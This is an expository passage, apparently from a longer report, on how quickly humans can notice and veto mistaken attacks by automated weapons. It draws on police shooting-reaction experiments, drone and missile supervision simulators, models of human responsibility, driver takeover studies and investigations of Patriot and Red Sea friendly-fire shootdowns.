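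In the 2014 account, some officers stopped pulling the trigger at once when the light went off. The average officer fired one more round and began a second pull, and the slowest completed six more pulls. Officers knew they would lose points for late pulls.

In the other two tests the officers had to pick out a pattern before firing.

| Task | Average time from the signal |
|---|---|
| One light comes on: start to pull | 0.25 s |
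| The light goes off: stop firing | 0.35 s |
| A full cluster of three lights appears, among incomplete ones: start to pull | 0.56 s |
| A full row of green lights appears, among distracting lights: start to pull | 0.46 s |

Waiting for three lights instead of one roughly doubled the time. The row test looks harder than the cluster test but was quicker, which the researchers attribute to officers seeing the row build up and getting ready. Getting ready came with more false shots, which rose from 3% of the rounds fired in the cluster test to 8% in the row test. Officers failed to fire when they should have in 1% of trials.

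### From seconds to rounds

The most quoted figure from this work is that an officer who takes 0.56 seconds to react to a stop signal could fire three or four more rounds. The number of rounds fired after the signal is roughly the rate of fire multiplied by the stopping time, rounded up or down depending on when in the firing cycle the signal comes.

| Time to stop | At 4 rounds a second | At 6 rounds a second |
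|---|---|---|
| 0.35 s | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 0.56 s | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 |
| 1.5 s | 6 | 9 |

Lewinski himself told Police Magazine that an officer can fire a semi-automatic pistol four times a second. At that rate, an officer could fire two or three late rounds in 0.56 seconds. Firing three or four would require about six rounds a second, which a practised shooter can reach. In the measured average of 0.35 seconds, an officer firing four rounds a second could fire one or two late rounds, which fits what the officers did.

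The last row is for the slowest officer, whose six extra trigger pulls take 1.5 seconds at four pulls a second. *Why So Many Shots Fired?* (2018), a blog post by Lexipol, a company that sells policies and training to police departments, says that some officers took up to 1.5 seconds to stop, but gives no source for that time. It may just be the six pulls converted into seconds.

A bigger problem with the 0.56 seconds is that it is the average time officers took to start firing, not to stop, when a full cluster of lights lit up. Lewinski and his co-authors applied it to stopping only as a hypothetical case. The stopping test used a single light, but a real signal to stop may well be as hard to read as a cluster.

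The figure fits a veto quite well, however. An operator watching an automatic weapon has to spot a pattern among distracting ones and then start a movement, as the cluster task required. A gun firing 75 rounds a second, as in the earlier example, fires 42 rounds in 0.56 seconds.

Alexander Jason, a crime-scene analyst, ran a stopping test in California in which officers used their own duty pistols. Police1's *“Excessive” shots and falling assailants* summarises it. Thirty-two officers stood five feet from a target, drew and fired as fast as they could at the sound of a buzzer, and were to stop when two 100-watt spotlights pointed at them came on. The spotlights lit at random, after a minimum of four intended shots. In this test 69% fired at least one extra shot, 17% fired two and 8% fired three. (The last two percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of officers out of 32, so they may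 be shares of firing runs.)

Jason explains the extra shots with two rules of thumb from other research: the brain needs about 0.3 seconds to evaluate a signal and at least 0.16 more to cancel an action it has prepared. These add up to 0.46 seconds, a tenth of a second more than the Tempe average. His test supports the general finding that most people who are firing fast can't stop instantly, but he had ties to Force Science, having taken its certification course the year before he published.

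### The Force Science Institute and its critics

William Lewinski founded the Force Science Institute, a private, for-profit company that trains police and consults on shootings. Its research can be used in court to defend officers, because if stopping takes time, an officer who fired into a falling man's back may not have meant to. Hudson and Lewinski report that in the four years before their 2004 paper, Lewinski gave expert testimony on human performance in 20 civil cases and 9 criminal cases and before 17 grand juries. According to Police Magazine, his work has kept a number of officers out of prison.

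The main critique comes from six researchers, five of them at the University of South Carolina. Three of the six reprint it in Alpert, Adams and Stoughton (2026), *What Litigators Need to Know about the ‘Science’ Behind Police-Use-of Force Expertise*, course material for South Carolina lawyers. The researchers examined 24 articles that the institute had collected in a book as its core research, and used three established scales to rate the methods of the 22 that reported data. They conclude that the work does not meet the Daubert standard, which American federal courts use to decide whether to admit scientific evidence. Under this standard, courts consider whether a claim is testable, whether it has passed peer review, how often the method is wrong and whether scientists in the field accept it.

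The 2014 article on starting and stopping fire is one of ten in the collection that appeared in *Law Enforcement Executive Forum*. Alpert and colleagues found no citations of any of the ten in Web of Science, an index commonly used to count citations. They say the publication isn't a recognised scientific journal and cite an earlier critic who found that it lacks the necessary peer review. They also note that it has listed Lewinski as an associate editor. The institute describes the journal as peer-reviewed in its summary.

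At a Police Executive Research Forum (PERF) meeting in Denver, Lewis Von Kliem of Force Science responded to the critique with a remark about three of its authors. In a separate reply to press criticism, Force Science said that its research had appeared in 27 peer-reviewed publications, including psychology journals and an ergonomics journal. Alpert and colleagues agree that some of it appeared in such publications, and one article, on where officers look before they shoot, has 90 citations. The stopping study appeared elsewhere, however, so these publications do not show whether it is sound.

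The basic times are well supported, although citation counts and an editor's double role are reasons to check the results. Psychologists have for generations found the same quarter-second delay before people begin responding to a light. Blair and colleagues, writing in the journal that later published the critique, call the Tempe results consistent with other research. The average stopping time of 0.35 seconds is also plausible compared with the stop-signal estimates.

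The critics have a stronger case when they object to applying results from a light box to a street. Lewinski argues that a real gunfight would only lengthen the times. He also told Police1 that in Tempe, shooters who were more motivated to shoot took longer to stop. But none of the five experiments, as Hudson and Lewinski describe them, varied motivation. Hudson and Lewinski stress that the lights were neutral and that they aimed to establish simple base rates. The averages are usable for that purpose, but the slow end of the range, which matters most for a veto, is based on an uncounted "significant number" and one officer's six trigger pulls.

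### Deciding whether to shoot

Blair and colleagues made the test more realistic by replacing the lights with people. At a conference for police tactical teams, they recruited 24 participants to play officers. They also recruited 30 "suspects", nearly all of them students without police experience. Both sides carried training pistols that fired wax-filled marking rounds. The officer turned to face a suspect ten feet away and, with gun already aimed, ordered the suspect to drop the weapon. The suspect held a pistol either pointing at the floor or against their own head. The researchers had told four in five suspects to try to shoot the officer at a moment of their choosing after the order, and the rest to surrender.

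The researchers timed the shots from the first movement of the suspect's gun hand by counting video frames, each a thirtieth of a second. In the 159 usable exchanges, the suspects fired after 0.38 seconds on average and the officers after 0.39. The suspect fired first in 49% of exchanges, the officer in 39%, and they fired simultaneously in the rest. The position of the suspect's gun made no significant difference.

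The officers had to see a movement, judge it hostile and fire, yet they took only 0.08 seconds longer than the Tempe officers took to pull a trigger in response to a light. They were experienced and knew every suspect had a gun, and most suspects did attack. The average also excludes 23 exchanges in which the suspect fired before the officer had finished the first command, and these probably gave officers the least warning. Blair and colleagues call the setting a best case.

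No officer shot the suspect in any of the 48 exchanges where the suspect surrendered. This result is encouraging but compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%. The officers were also withholding a shot, as an operator in the loop does by not approving an attack, rather than halting an attack that was already running.

Head, Tenan and colleagues (2017), in *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance*, got much worse results with live ammunition. Twenty American infantrymen fired a carbine from a foxhole at silhouettes that popped up 25, 50 or 100 metres away for 0.6 seconds each. They were to shoot if white lines on the silhouette formed a T, and hold fire if the upright of the T was tilted. Each run had 30 targets, including six no-shoot targets.

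Each soldier did the shooting task twice, on different days. He did it once after watching a documentary about trains for 49 minutes and once after spending 49 minutes at a computer, pressing a button for every digit from 1 to 9 except 3. The soldiers fired at 48% of the no-shoot targets after the computer task, or about three in each run, compared with 32%, or about two, after the documentary. Their aim was no worse after the computer task, and they missed no more of the targets they were supposed to engage.

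Soldiers' average response times were nearly the same after the computer task (792 milliseconds) and after the film (795 milliseconds). After the computer task, the soldiers who fired fastest made the most wrong shots. This link between speed and error was weaker after the film and not statistically significant. Head and colleagues suggest that tired soldiers fired faster and less carefully, but the average response times don't show that they fired faster.

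The soldiers were mentally fatigued, not short of sleep, since the experimenters had told them to sleep at least seven hours. The tiring task and the shooting both required them to hold back a habitual response, which Head and colleagues think may have enlarged the effect. A long night of radio watch might impair soldiers less, or differently.

Fresh soldiers had a high error rate because four in five targets were to be shot, so firing became a habit. A supervisor on the loop has the opposite habit, because on most shifts the right action is to do nothing. Fatigue would be more likely to make a supervisor miss a necessary veto than issue a needless one. The computer task provides slight evidence for this. Soldiers failed to respond to 10% of digits in the first quarter of the session and 19% in the last, while their wrong presses did not rise significantly.

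The 48% is a share of no-shoot targets, so it can't be compared with a share of people. Suppose that 28% of participants in another experiment made at least one error. An error rate of about 3.2% per decision would produce that figure if each participant faced ten separate decisions, but the rate would have to be 28% if each faced only one.

### What the participants already knew

The people in the timing experiments knew what signal to expect and what it meant. In Tempe, a light going off meant "stop". No officer had to wonder whether the signal was wrong, and stopping had no harmful consequences. Even the soldiers on the range, who made many errors, had learned and practised the rule about the T.

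Kliem and Blake, writing for Force Science, acknowledge in *Force Science validates legacy research findings* that participants in laboratory experiments are "focused on a clear 'go' signal" and have already decided to shoot when it comes. They treat laboratory times as a baseline, the fastest an officer can manage in similar conditions. In one laboratory study they cite, officers holding a drawn pistol just below eye level took 0.83 seconds on average to return fire. In a staged traffic stop, where only one of three trials was meant to turn violent, some officers took nearly 2.5 seconds, although that included moving and drawing the gun.

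Real signals also take time to unfold, whereas the light in an experiment switches off instantly and timing starts at that moment. Jason filmed five volunteers dropping to a mat as quickly as they could, and they took 1.1 seconds on average. An officer watching someone fall can't tell at first whether the person is collapsing or taking cover.

A gunner's 0.35 seconds start when the order to cease fire reaches him, so the experiments leave out the time spent relaying the order. They also leave out machine delay.

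These experiments therefore give good values for how long people take to notice an expected signal and to press the control. They don't measure how long people take to recognise that a machine has chosen the wrong target, which requires experiments with people who supervise automation. An operator who needs 0.56 seconds to spot a known pattern and begin to press would have 0.14 seconds of the 0.7-second window left to find out that the machine was wrong, decide to stop it and wait for the command to take effect.

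## Simulator studies of people supervising automated weapons

Researchers use simulators to study how people recognise that an automated weapon has chosen the wrong target, a step the shooting experiments did not include. Software controls several drones or missiles and picks or recommends targets, and the researchers make some of its choices wrong. They count the mistaken attacks that go ahead to measure how often supervisors miss an error. Figures for how many seconds a supervisor needs to stop a mistaken attack are harder to find, because researchers did much of this work to help one operator manage more vehicles.

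### Management by consent and management by exception

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation, and several of the experiments below use their scale. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer acts and ignores the person. At level 5, called management by consent, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, called management by exception, the computer "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". At level 7 the computer acts first and tells the person afterwards.

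The countdown to automatic action matters most when several attacks are due at the same time. Suppose four drones signal at the same moment that they are about to attack, the countdown is 30 seconds, and the operator needs 9 seconds to check each target. The operator finishes the third check at 27 seconds and would finish the fourth at 36. Under exception, the fourth drone attacks at 30 seconds with its target unchecked, whereas under consent it waits and attacks 6 seconds later. Under exception, the operator could also veto the fourth attack as a precaution and check the target afterwards. The delay does little harm if the drone can circle and try again, but it could be fatal if the target is an incoming missile.

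Heath Ruff, Sundaram Narayanan and Mark Draper compared the two schemes with manual control in 2002, using up to four simulated drones. Cummings and Mitchell summarise the results in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. Consent had clear advantages over manual control. In the first study, it gave the best performance and the best situation awareness (knowledge of what is present, what it means and what will happen next). A second study found no difference, so the results for exception were mixed.

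Cummings and Mitchell object that these studies applied one level of automation to everything the drones did, including flying, navigating and attacking. Participants who did better under consent may have benefited from help with the route. The results therefore support consent for managing drones in general, but they don't isolate its effect on the decision to attack.

### Four drones and a veto of up to thirty seconds

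To avoid this problem, Cummings and Mitchell kept the automation of flying and navigation constant and varied only the help with the strike schedule and the attacks. Twelve people (students, officer cadets and serving military personnel) each supervised four simulated drones sent to destroy air defences. After at least 90 minutes of training, each participant did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected events and one with 13. In the busier session, events came in groups of two or three within a minute.

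The researchers assigned three participants to each of four versions of the software. The simplest listed the schedule as a table, and the second showed it as a coloured timeline. The third also flagged upcoming busy periods and suggested changes. In these three versions, participants armed and fired the weapons themselves. The fourth used management by exception, arming and firing automatically unless the participant vetoed the action. Up to 30 seconds before each action, a box for vetoing it appeared beside the drone's timeline, yellow for arming and red for firing.

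Occasionally, a chat message removed a target from the strike order. A participant who missed or forgot the message could still destroy that target. Participants did this seven times in the busy sessions and once in the quiet ones.

| Session | Wrong targets destroyed | Nominal chances for the error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 1 | 24 | 4% |
| Busy | 7 | 36 | 19% |

The shares are rough, and the true rates may be somewhat higher. Each participant nominally had two chances to make the error in the quiet session and three in the busy one, but if a drone never reached the removed target, its operator had no chance to make it.

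The difference was statistically significant between busy and quiet sessions but not between the four versions, although participants using the exception version destroyed more wrong targets than those with either timeline. Cummings and Mitchell read this as evidence of automation bias. The participants using the exception version had scored best on questions about what was currently happening, so they had attention to spare for checking, but they let the computer fire.

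That interpretation is based on three people with at most fifteen chances to make a mistake. The participants who used the plain table also destroyed more wrong targets than those with the timelines, although they had no automatic firing to trust. A simpler explanation for both groups' errors is that participants had to connect the reason to hold fire, which was in a chat message, with weapon controls elsewhere on the screens, and a longer countdown doesn't help an operator who has forgotten the message.

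The 30-second countdown may also have actually been shorter. The simulation ran about four times faster than real time, and Cummings and Mitchell don't specify whether the countdown used simulated or real time. If it used simulated time, participants had at most 7.5 seconds. The software recorded every mouse click, but the paper gives no response times for the vetoes.

The study does report one long delay in noticing a problem. An overloaded participant who tried to control all four drones took nearly five minutes to notice that one had stopped following its plan and was circling at a target. He missed six targets. Another overloaded participant attended to two drones at a time, ignored the rest and missed only three. This second strategy would be dangerous under management by exception, because the ignored drones would keep attacking. Because the score rewarded finished strikes, a supervisor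 trying to maximise it might sensibly neglect the vetoes.

Cummings and Mitchell conclude that management by exception may be unsuitable where a wrong automatic action, such as releasing a weapon, would have severe consequences, even if it improves overall performance. They consider high levels of automation more acceptable for reconnaissance.

Their experiment offers less support for consent as the alternative. They treat the version that flagged busy periods as the closest to consent, and it produced the worst scores under high workload. But that version advised participants on scheduling rather than proposing an attack and waiting for approval. Its users did badly mainly because they kept asking for later deadlines, which gave them more to keep track of.

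### Following a wrong recommendation

Automation bias can cause errors of commission, in which an operator does something wrong because the machine recommends it, and errors of omission, in which an operator fails to do something necessary because the machine gives no warning. An operator in the loop who approves a bad attack makes the first kind of error, and a supervisor on the loop who lets the attack run makes the second.

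Cummings and Guerlain tested for the first kind in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, while helping to design controls for the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the US Navy could redirect in flight. The Navy expected a single strike to include up to 128 missiles and wanted some to circle until a new target appeared. An operator would then have to choose quickly which missile to send.

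The participants were 64 engineering students, each with about an hour and a half of training. They worked from a printed grid with missiles down the side and targets across the top. When a new target appeared, the grid showed which missiles could reach it and how long remained to redirect each one. The participant circled the best choice while another student timed the decision with a stopwatch.

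Each student did the task twice, once with the plain grid and once with a computer's ranked recommendations of three missiles. In the trial with recommendations, the briefing for half of the students included intelligence that made the computer's first choice wrong but that its formula could not take into account.

Students decided significantly faster with the recommendations. Cummings and Guerlain report the statistical tests but not the times in seconds. Overall, the recommendations did not significantly change how many students answered correctly, but students gave more wrong answers when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right.

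The students also took no longer to decide when the recommendation was wrong. Stopping to resolve the conflict between the briefing and the ranking should have slowed them down, so apparently many didn't see it. A supervisor's fast response in halting an engagement therefore isn't evidence of a good one, and an average response time can include responses from many people who never recognised the error.

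Choosing the wrong missile for a real target is a milder mistake than attacking an airliner, and the students were not stopping anything. They also had little experience, though experience may not protect people much against automation bias. In a 2001 study by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder, cited by Cummings and Guerlain, pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft did better with a computer adviser than unaided pilots did when the advice was right, and worse when it was wrong. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, also finds that interface design can contribute to the bias even among highly trained users, including pilots.

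Sarter and Schroeder recommended that displays present information rather than recommend an action, unless the recommendations are perfectly reliable. Cummings and Guerlain took a similar approach with the Tomahawk. They let the computer do the tedious, rule-based search for missiles that could reach the target, but removed the ranking until they understood the bias better. On an air-defence screen, the same approach would make a track's speed, height and radio responses at least as prominent as the symbol that marks it as hostile, though the operator would need time to read them.

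### The time spent on checking

*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises experiments that the US Air Force Research Laboratory ran between 2008 and 2013. In one experiment, participants supervised one or three simulated drones and chose new routes with varying amounts of computer help. They took longer when the level of automation was high, because they spent time checking the computer's suggestions, which were sometimes wrong.

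In a later experiment with a heavier workload, the participants seem to have stopped checking as carefully. Under high automation, they missed an error that came after a series of correct routes. When they did more of the routing themselves, the software's reliability affected their performance less.

A supervisor therefore has to either spend time checking the weapon's decisions or miss some of its errors. Suppose a weapon proposes 100 attacks, 2 of them wrong, and a reliable check takes 10 seconds. Checking them all takes 1,000 seconds, or more than eight minutes for each error found. Checking one in four takes 250 seconds but misses three-quarters of the errors on average. As the weapon improves, each error takes longer to find, so a supervisor has more reason to stop checking.

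The laboratory also tried adjusting the automation to the operator's performance. When participants did badly at several tasks, the software took over more of the image analysis. This improved their performance, and they preferred it to a fixed level of automation. But the level went up more often than it came down, because participants did well with the extra help and rarely met the condition for reducing it. The researchers then made it easier for the level to come down.

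A weapon with a similar scheme could switch an overloaded operator from consent, where each attack needs approval, to exception, where attacks proceed unless the operator vetoes them. The switch would happen when the operator was least able to veto an attack. It would be safer to slow the attacks down where the threat allows it.

When participants could set the automation level themselves, they did slightly better at a separate task of spotting changes, possibly because choosing the level kept them alert, but they were slightly slower at the image task. Highly extraverted participants chose the highest level, which needed a response only to veto the software's recommendation, while less extraverted ones chose a level that required their consent. Ruff and Calhoun don't report that either group was better at catching errors, so this difference isn't a reason to select crews by personality.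 It does suggest that some operators will supervise a weapon with both modes more closely than others.

Another of the laboratory's experiments examined a delay that any operator of several drones faces. After switching to a different drone's camera, the operator sees new ground from a new angle and has to work out where the camera is pointing. The researchers compared an instant switch with a 7.5-second animation that flew out from the old view in half a second, paused over the area for 2 seconds and flew in to the new view over 5 seconds. Although the animation took longer, participants who saw such a transition made better decisions about where to point the camera next. The results also supported letting the participant control the overview.

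The extra seconds were useful because the task left time for them. In the earlier example, the operator had 10 seconds to wave off a diving munition. A supervisor who spent 7.5 seconds on the transition would have 2.5 left to recognise the target and press the control. An instant switch would leave all 10 seconds, but the supervisor would start without knowing where the camera was pointing.

### How much the supervisor contributes

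If supervisors often accept what the machine proposes, one can ask how much difference they make to its attacks. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to calculate this. The model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. For a variable whose possible values have probabilities *p*, the entropy is

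*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

It is zero when the outcome is certain, and for a choice between two outcomes it reaches its maximum of 1 when they are equally likely. The human share is then

*Resp*(*Z*) = *H*(*Z*|*Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

*Z* is the outcome for an object, either attacked or not attacked. *Y* is the machine's classification of the object, either target or harmless. *H*(*Z*|*Y*) is the uncertainty about the outcome once the classification is known. The human share is 0 if every object classified as a target is attacked and every other object is spared, because the classification then predicts the outcome perfectly. The share is 1 if the classification doesn't help predict the outcome.

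In a hypothetical case, the machine marks 20 of 100 objects as targets. The supervisor vetoes 2 of the 20 attacks and orders no additional attacks.

1. The system attacks 18 objects out of 100, so *H*(*Z*) is about 0.68.
2. Among the 20 marked objects, 10% escape attack, which gives an entropy of about 0.47. The other 80 are never attacked and add nothing. The average over all 100 objects is 0.2 × 0.47, or about 0.094.
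3. The human share is 0.094 ÷ 0.68, or about 14%.

The table repeats the calculation for other supervisors watching the same machine.

| What the supervisor does | Attacks that go ahead | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| Vetoes nothing | 20 | 0% |
| Vetoes 2 attacks, but 1 veto comes too late | 19 | 8% |
| Vetoes 2 attacks in time | 18 | 14% |
| Vetoes 10 attacks at random | 10 | 43% |

In the last row, a supervisor who vetoes at random gets a large share without making the attacks any more accurate. The share measures only influence, so it should be reported with an error rate.

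Douer and Meyer avoid random vetoes by assuming an ideal supervisor, who knows how good the machine is and correctly weighs its classification against independent evidence. They describe the abilities of the person and the machine by their *sensitivity*, the number of standard deviations between the average target and the average harmless object as each observer perceives them. Shown one target and one harmless object, an observer with a sensitivity of 1 picks out the target about 76% of the time, and one with a sensitivity of 2 does so about 92% of the time.

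In the main numerical case, one object in five is a target, and hits and mistakes carry the same values for the person and the machine. The human share drops below 20% when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person, and is close to zero when the machine is three times as sensitive. If the two are equally sensitive, the share is 40% to 60% when both are good at the task and 60% to 80% when both are poor at it.

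The share also depends on how far the supervisor and the designers agree about how serious a mistake would be. If they disagree strongly, for example because the supervisor is much more worried about killing civilians, the share can rise to 40% or 50% even when the machine is three times as sensitive as the supervisor. A supervisor who is worse than the machine at telling targets apart can still change many outcomes by insisting on stronger evidence before an attack.

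Douer and Meyer conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, because the person may have the formal power to decide but contribute almost nothing. They warn that the person may take the blame for outcomes the machine determined. The argument is particularly strong when the operator's screen shows only the machine's own classification, because the ideal supervisor in the model would follow it every time.

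A veto can still be valuable when the average human share is low. Suppose the machine marks 1,000 of 5,000 objects as targets and the supervisor vetoes one attack, on an airliner. The human share is only about 0.3%, even though the supervisor has saved everyone on board, because entropy depends on how often the person changes the outcome and a rare rescue gets no extra weight.

Douer and Meyer acknowledge that the model also ignores time. With time left out, they find that an operator in the loop and a supervisor on the loop can have the same share, because both can overrule the machine, but delay affects the two shares differently. In the invented case above, a late veto allowed an attack to go ahead and cut the supervisor's share from 14% to 8%. If the same person were in the loop, willing to approve 18 of the 20 attacks but answering only half of the requests in time, about 9 attacks would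 go ahead and the calculated share would rise to about 45%. Most of that increase comes from hesitation, which prevents attacks in this arrangement.

### Drivers resuming control of automated cars

Researchers have timed far more people taking over from automated cars than from automated weapons. In a typical simulator experiment, the car drives itself while the participant watches the road, reads or plays a game. The car then sounds an alarm because there is something ahead that it can't handle, such as a stopped vehicle in its lane. The takeover time runs from the alarm until the driver brakes, steers or otherwise takes control.

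*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from about 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations, after an alarm they could hear or feel, and when they had already taken over in the same experiment. They were slower when they were holding a device or doing something that kept their eyes off the road.

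The 2.7-second figure is hard to apply to people supervising weapons because drivers often take longer to act when they have more time. It also doesn't measure how well the drivers understood the road when they acted.

In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) measured how long people need to understand a traffic scene. They showed 34 participants animated clips of traffic on a three-lane road, lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the surrounding cars on a top-down view of the road and indicated how fast each was moving relative to their own car. Errors in the number and position of the cars fell as the clips got longer, then levelled off at about 7 to 12 seconds. Judgments of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

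Many drivers in the takeover experiments must therefore have touched the controls before they fully understood the traffic around them. They could do this because braking for an obstacle ahead doesn't require knowing the speed of every car behind. Similarly, a supervisor can veto an attack before understanding everything on the screen, if a needless veto would do little harm.

Some of the driving results should also hold for weapons. An operator who is looking at another screen or holding a radio will probably respond more slowly, an audible alarm should help, and a person who has practised a veto should be faster than one doing it for the first time. Supervisors also need several seconds to understand an unfamiliar scene, and the exact time depends on the display. An air-defence console shows a track's speed as a number, so the operator doesn't have to watch the track for 20 seconds to judge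 its speed, but does need other evidence to tell whether it is an airliner.

The takeover alarm tells the driver that the automation needs help, and the driver's reaction time is measured from when it sounds. A weapon that has mistaken an airliner for a missile would not give a similar warning, because it has not detected its error. It may sound an alarm when it attacks, but the same alarm would accompany every correct attack. The driver's 2.7 seconds therefore exclude most of the time a weapon supervisor would need to recognise that the weapon is wrong.

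## Live engagements reconstructed by investigators

Investigators of a real shootdown have to use radar logs, radio recordings and witnesses to work out when an operator could first have seen the error, and the published accounts often give times only to the minute. In simulator studies, researchers know this time to the second because they plant the error themselves.

In most of the cases, a person decided to fire because a computer or a crew had mistaken a friendly or civilian aircraft for a threat. Few were failures to stop an automatic weapon. In the clearest exception, the second Patriot shootdown of 2003, the launcher fired by itself after an officer gave an order that he didn't mean as an order to fire.

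### The Tornado over Kuwait, March 2003

At 23:48 GMT on 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew. The aircraft had just begun its descent and was at 17,938 feet. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF board of inquiry, which had access to the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses.

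The board's sequence is short:

1. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the Tornado appeared on their screen. Its symbol marked it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and it was coming straight at them.
2. The crew challenged it with their identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which sends a coded signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically. They got no answer.
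3. They launched in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. They had about one minute to decide.

One 2026 report gives the operator less than ten seconds, which conflicts with the board's figure of one minute. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) doesn't support the shorter time. Hawley, a US Army Research Laboratory psychologist who has worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, gives no number of seconds for the two shootdowns, but he quotes an email from Major General Michael Vane describing an operator's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Vane's minute is a figure of speech, but it is closer to the board's figure than to ten seconds. The shorter figure could describe part of the engagement, such as the time left after the failed IFF check. Without evidence for that, the board's minute is the better figure.

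It is less clear whether the battery was in automatic mode. The board lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, but by this it means that the battery was working without direct links to its battalion headquarters. It describes the crew deciding to fire and then launching, which puts them in the loop. Hawley treats both shootdowns as results of the Army's reliance on automatic mode, but doesn't state which mode this battery was using. If the board's description is right, the crew could have saved the Tornado by doing nothing, without having to veto a launch. The board concluded that if they had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

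In a Patriot crew, a tactical control officer identifies the target and decides whether to fire, and an assistant fires the missile, according to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004). The officer could therefore have prevented the launch by telling the assistant not to fire, which should have taken little time.

The crew lacked information that might have given them a reason to wait. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, and they couldn't see the wider air picture. Nobody had loaded the codes for one of the two relevant IFF modes. The Tornado's equipment for the other mode had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit didn't show, so the aircrew didn't know that their aircraft wasn't responding to IFF signals.

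The crew might still have had time to check by radio within the minute if they had asked at once. As a hypothetical example, if the exchange with headquarters took four 5-second messages, two in each direction, and headquarters needed 20 seconds to look up returning flights, the crew would have had their answer after 40 seconds. But the board found that the Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had drilled this crew on generic threats rather than on false alarms.

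*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story, reports that a US Central Command board also investigated and found that the crew had fired "in perceived self-defense" and within the rules. Command officials blamed the misidentification on the aircraft's transponder, according to the story. The British board named eight contributory factors, one of which was the Tornado's IFF. Its list is more useful for judging a veto, because the missing codes, poor communications and training all affected what a crew could do in a minute.

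### The F/A-18 over Iraq, April 2003

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before any further launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but ordered crews to put the launchers on standby. Hawley explains that the system could then select a target but couldn't fire until at least one launcher returned to ready status, which gave the officer in charge a part in the firing decision again.

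On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track, which the system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer running the battle from the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Hawley believes the director either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

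The interceptor was a PAC-3, a version of the Patriot missile that destroys its target by hitting it and uses its own seeker in the last part of the flight. There was no ballistic missile in the air, and the interceptor instead found and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 flying nearby, killing the pilot.

The director did not realise that his order had moved the battalion from in the loop to on the loop, so he had no reason to start watching for a launch he might need to stop.

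The time left for a veto was the launcher's time to change status plus the missile's flight time. Hawley's diagram of a Patriot engagement includes a final point at which the operator can abort a missile in flight, so a halt after launch was possible in principle. He gives no flight time, but at the 1,000 metres per second assumed in the earlier worked example, a missile would reach an aircraft 20 km away in 20 seconds.

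An Army board of inquiry decided that the director had enough evidence to end the engagement after the launch, and recommended that a general formally reprimand him for not doing so. Hawley calls this an obvious case of hindsight bias and considers the reprimand unwarranted. The disagreement depends on what the director could have known in those seconds. He would have had to notice that his order had fired a missile, work out that the track was false and send an abort. The false track was reason enough to stop, even if he didn't know about the F/A-18. But the screen still showed a ballistic missile, and Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged a friendly aircraft. Hawley's view is more convincing than the board's, though a second-by-second record of the display could change that.

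The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then barred them from firing without specific approval for each shot, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such approval, so the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war. No more Iraqi ballistic missiles came and the units launched nothing more, so the effect the delay would have had is unknown.

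The Army changed its training afterwards, and crews now practise situations like those of 2003 and learn to check why the system has classified a track as it has. Hawley welcomes the change but reports that similar errors still occur in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when a test departs from its script.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The most detailed recent case involves the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which was responsible for the air defence of the ships around the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking shipping and warships in the area with drones and missiles. On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, the cruiser fired two SM-2 missiles at two of the Truman's F/A-18F Super Hornets, hitting one and narrowly missing the other. All four aviators survived.

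The Navy published a redacted version of its investigation a year later, along with reports on three other mishaps from the same deployment (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations*, 2025). Air Force Times gives the fullest timeline from the 152-page report, with times in GMT.

| Time, 21 December | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 17:00 | US aircraft launch for planned strikes |
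| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | Link 16, the data network that connects the ships and jets, is down |
| Later that evening | After an early Houthi response, commanders reassign strike aircraft to air defence; the aircraft then start returning to the carrier |
| 23:25 | The strike group's legal adviser sees friendly markings on a track that the group had taken for an anti-ship missile; a voice on the radio says, "Stop shooting at us" |
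| 23:25 to 23:26 | The Gettysburg fires both missiles |
| Until almost 23:30 | The battle watch captain gives no order to stop |

The warnings and both missile launches happened during 23:25 and 23:26. The order of events within those two minutes isn't public, so it's unclear whether the warnings came before the second launch.

#### How the captain came to fire

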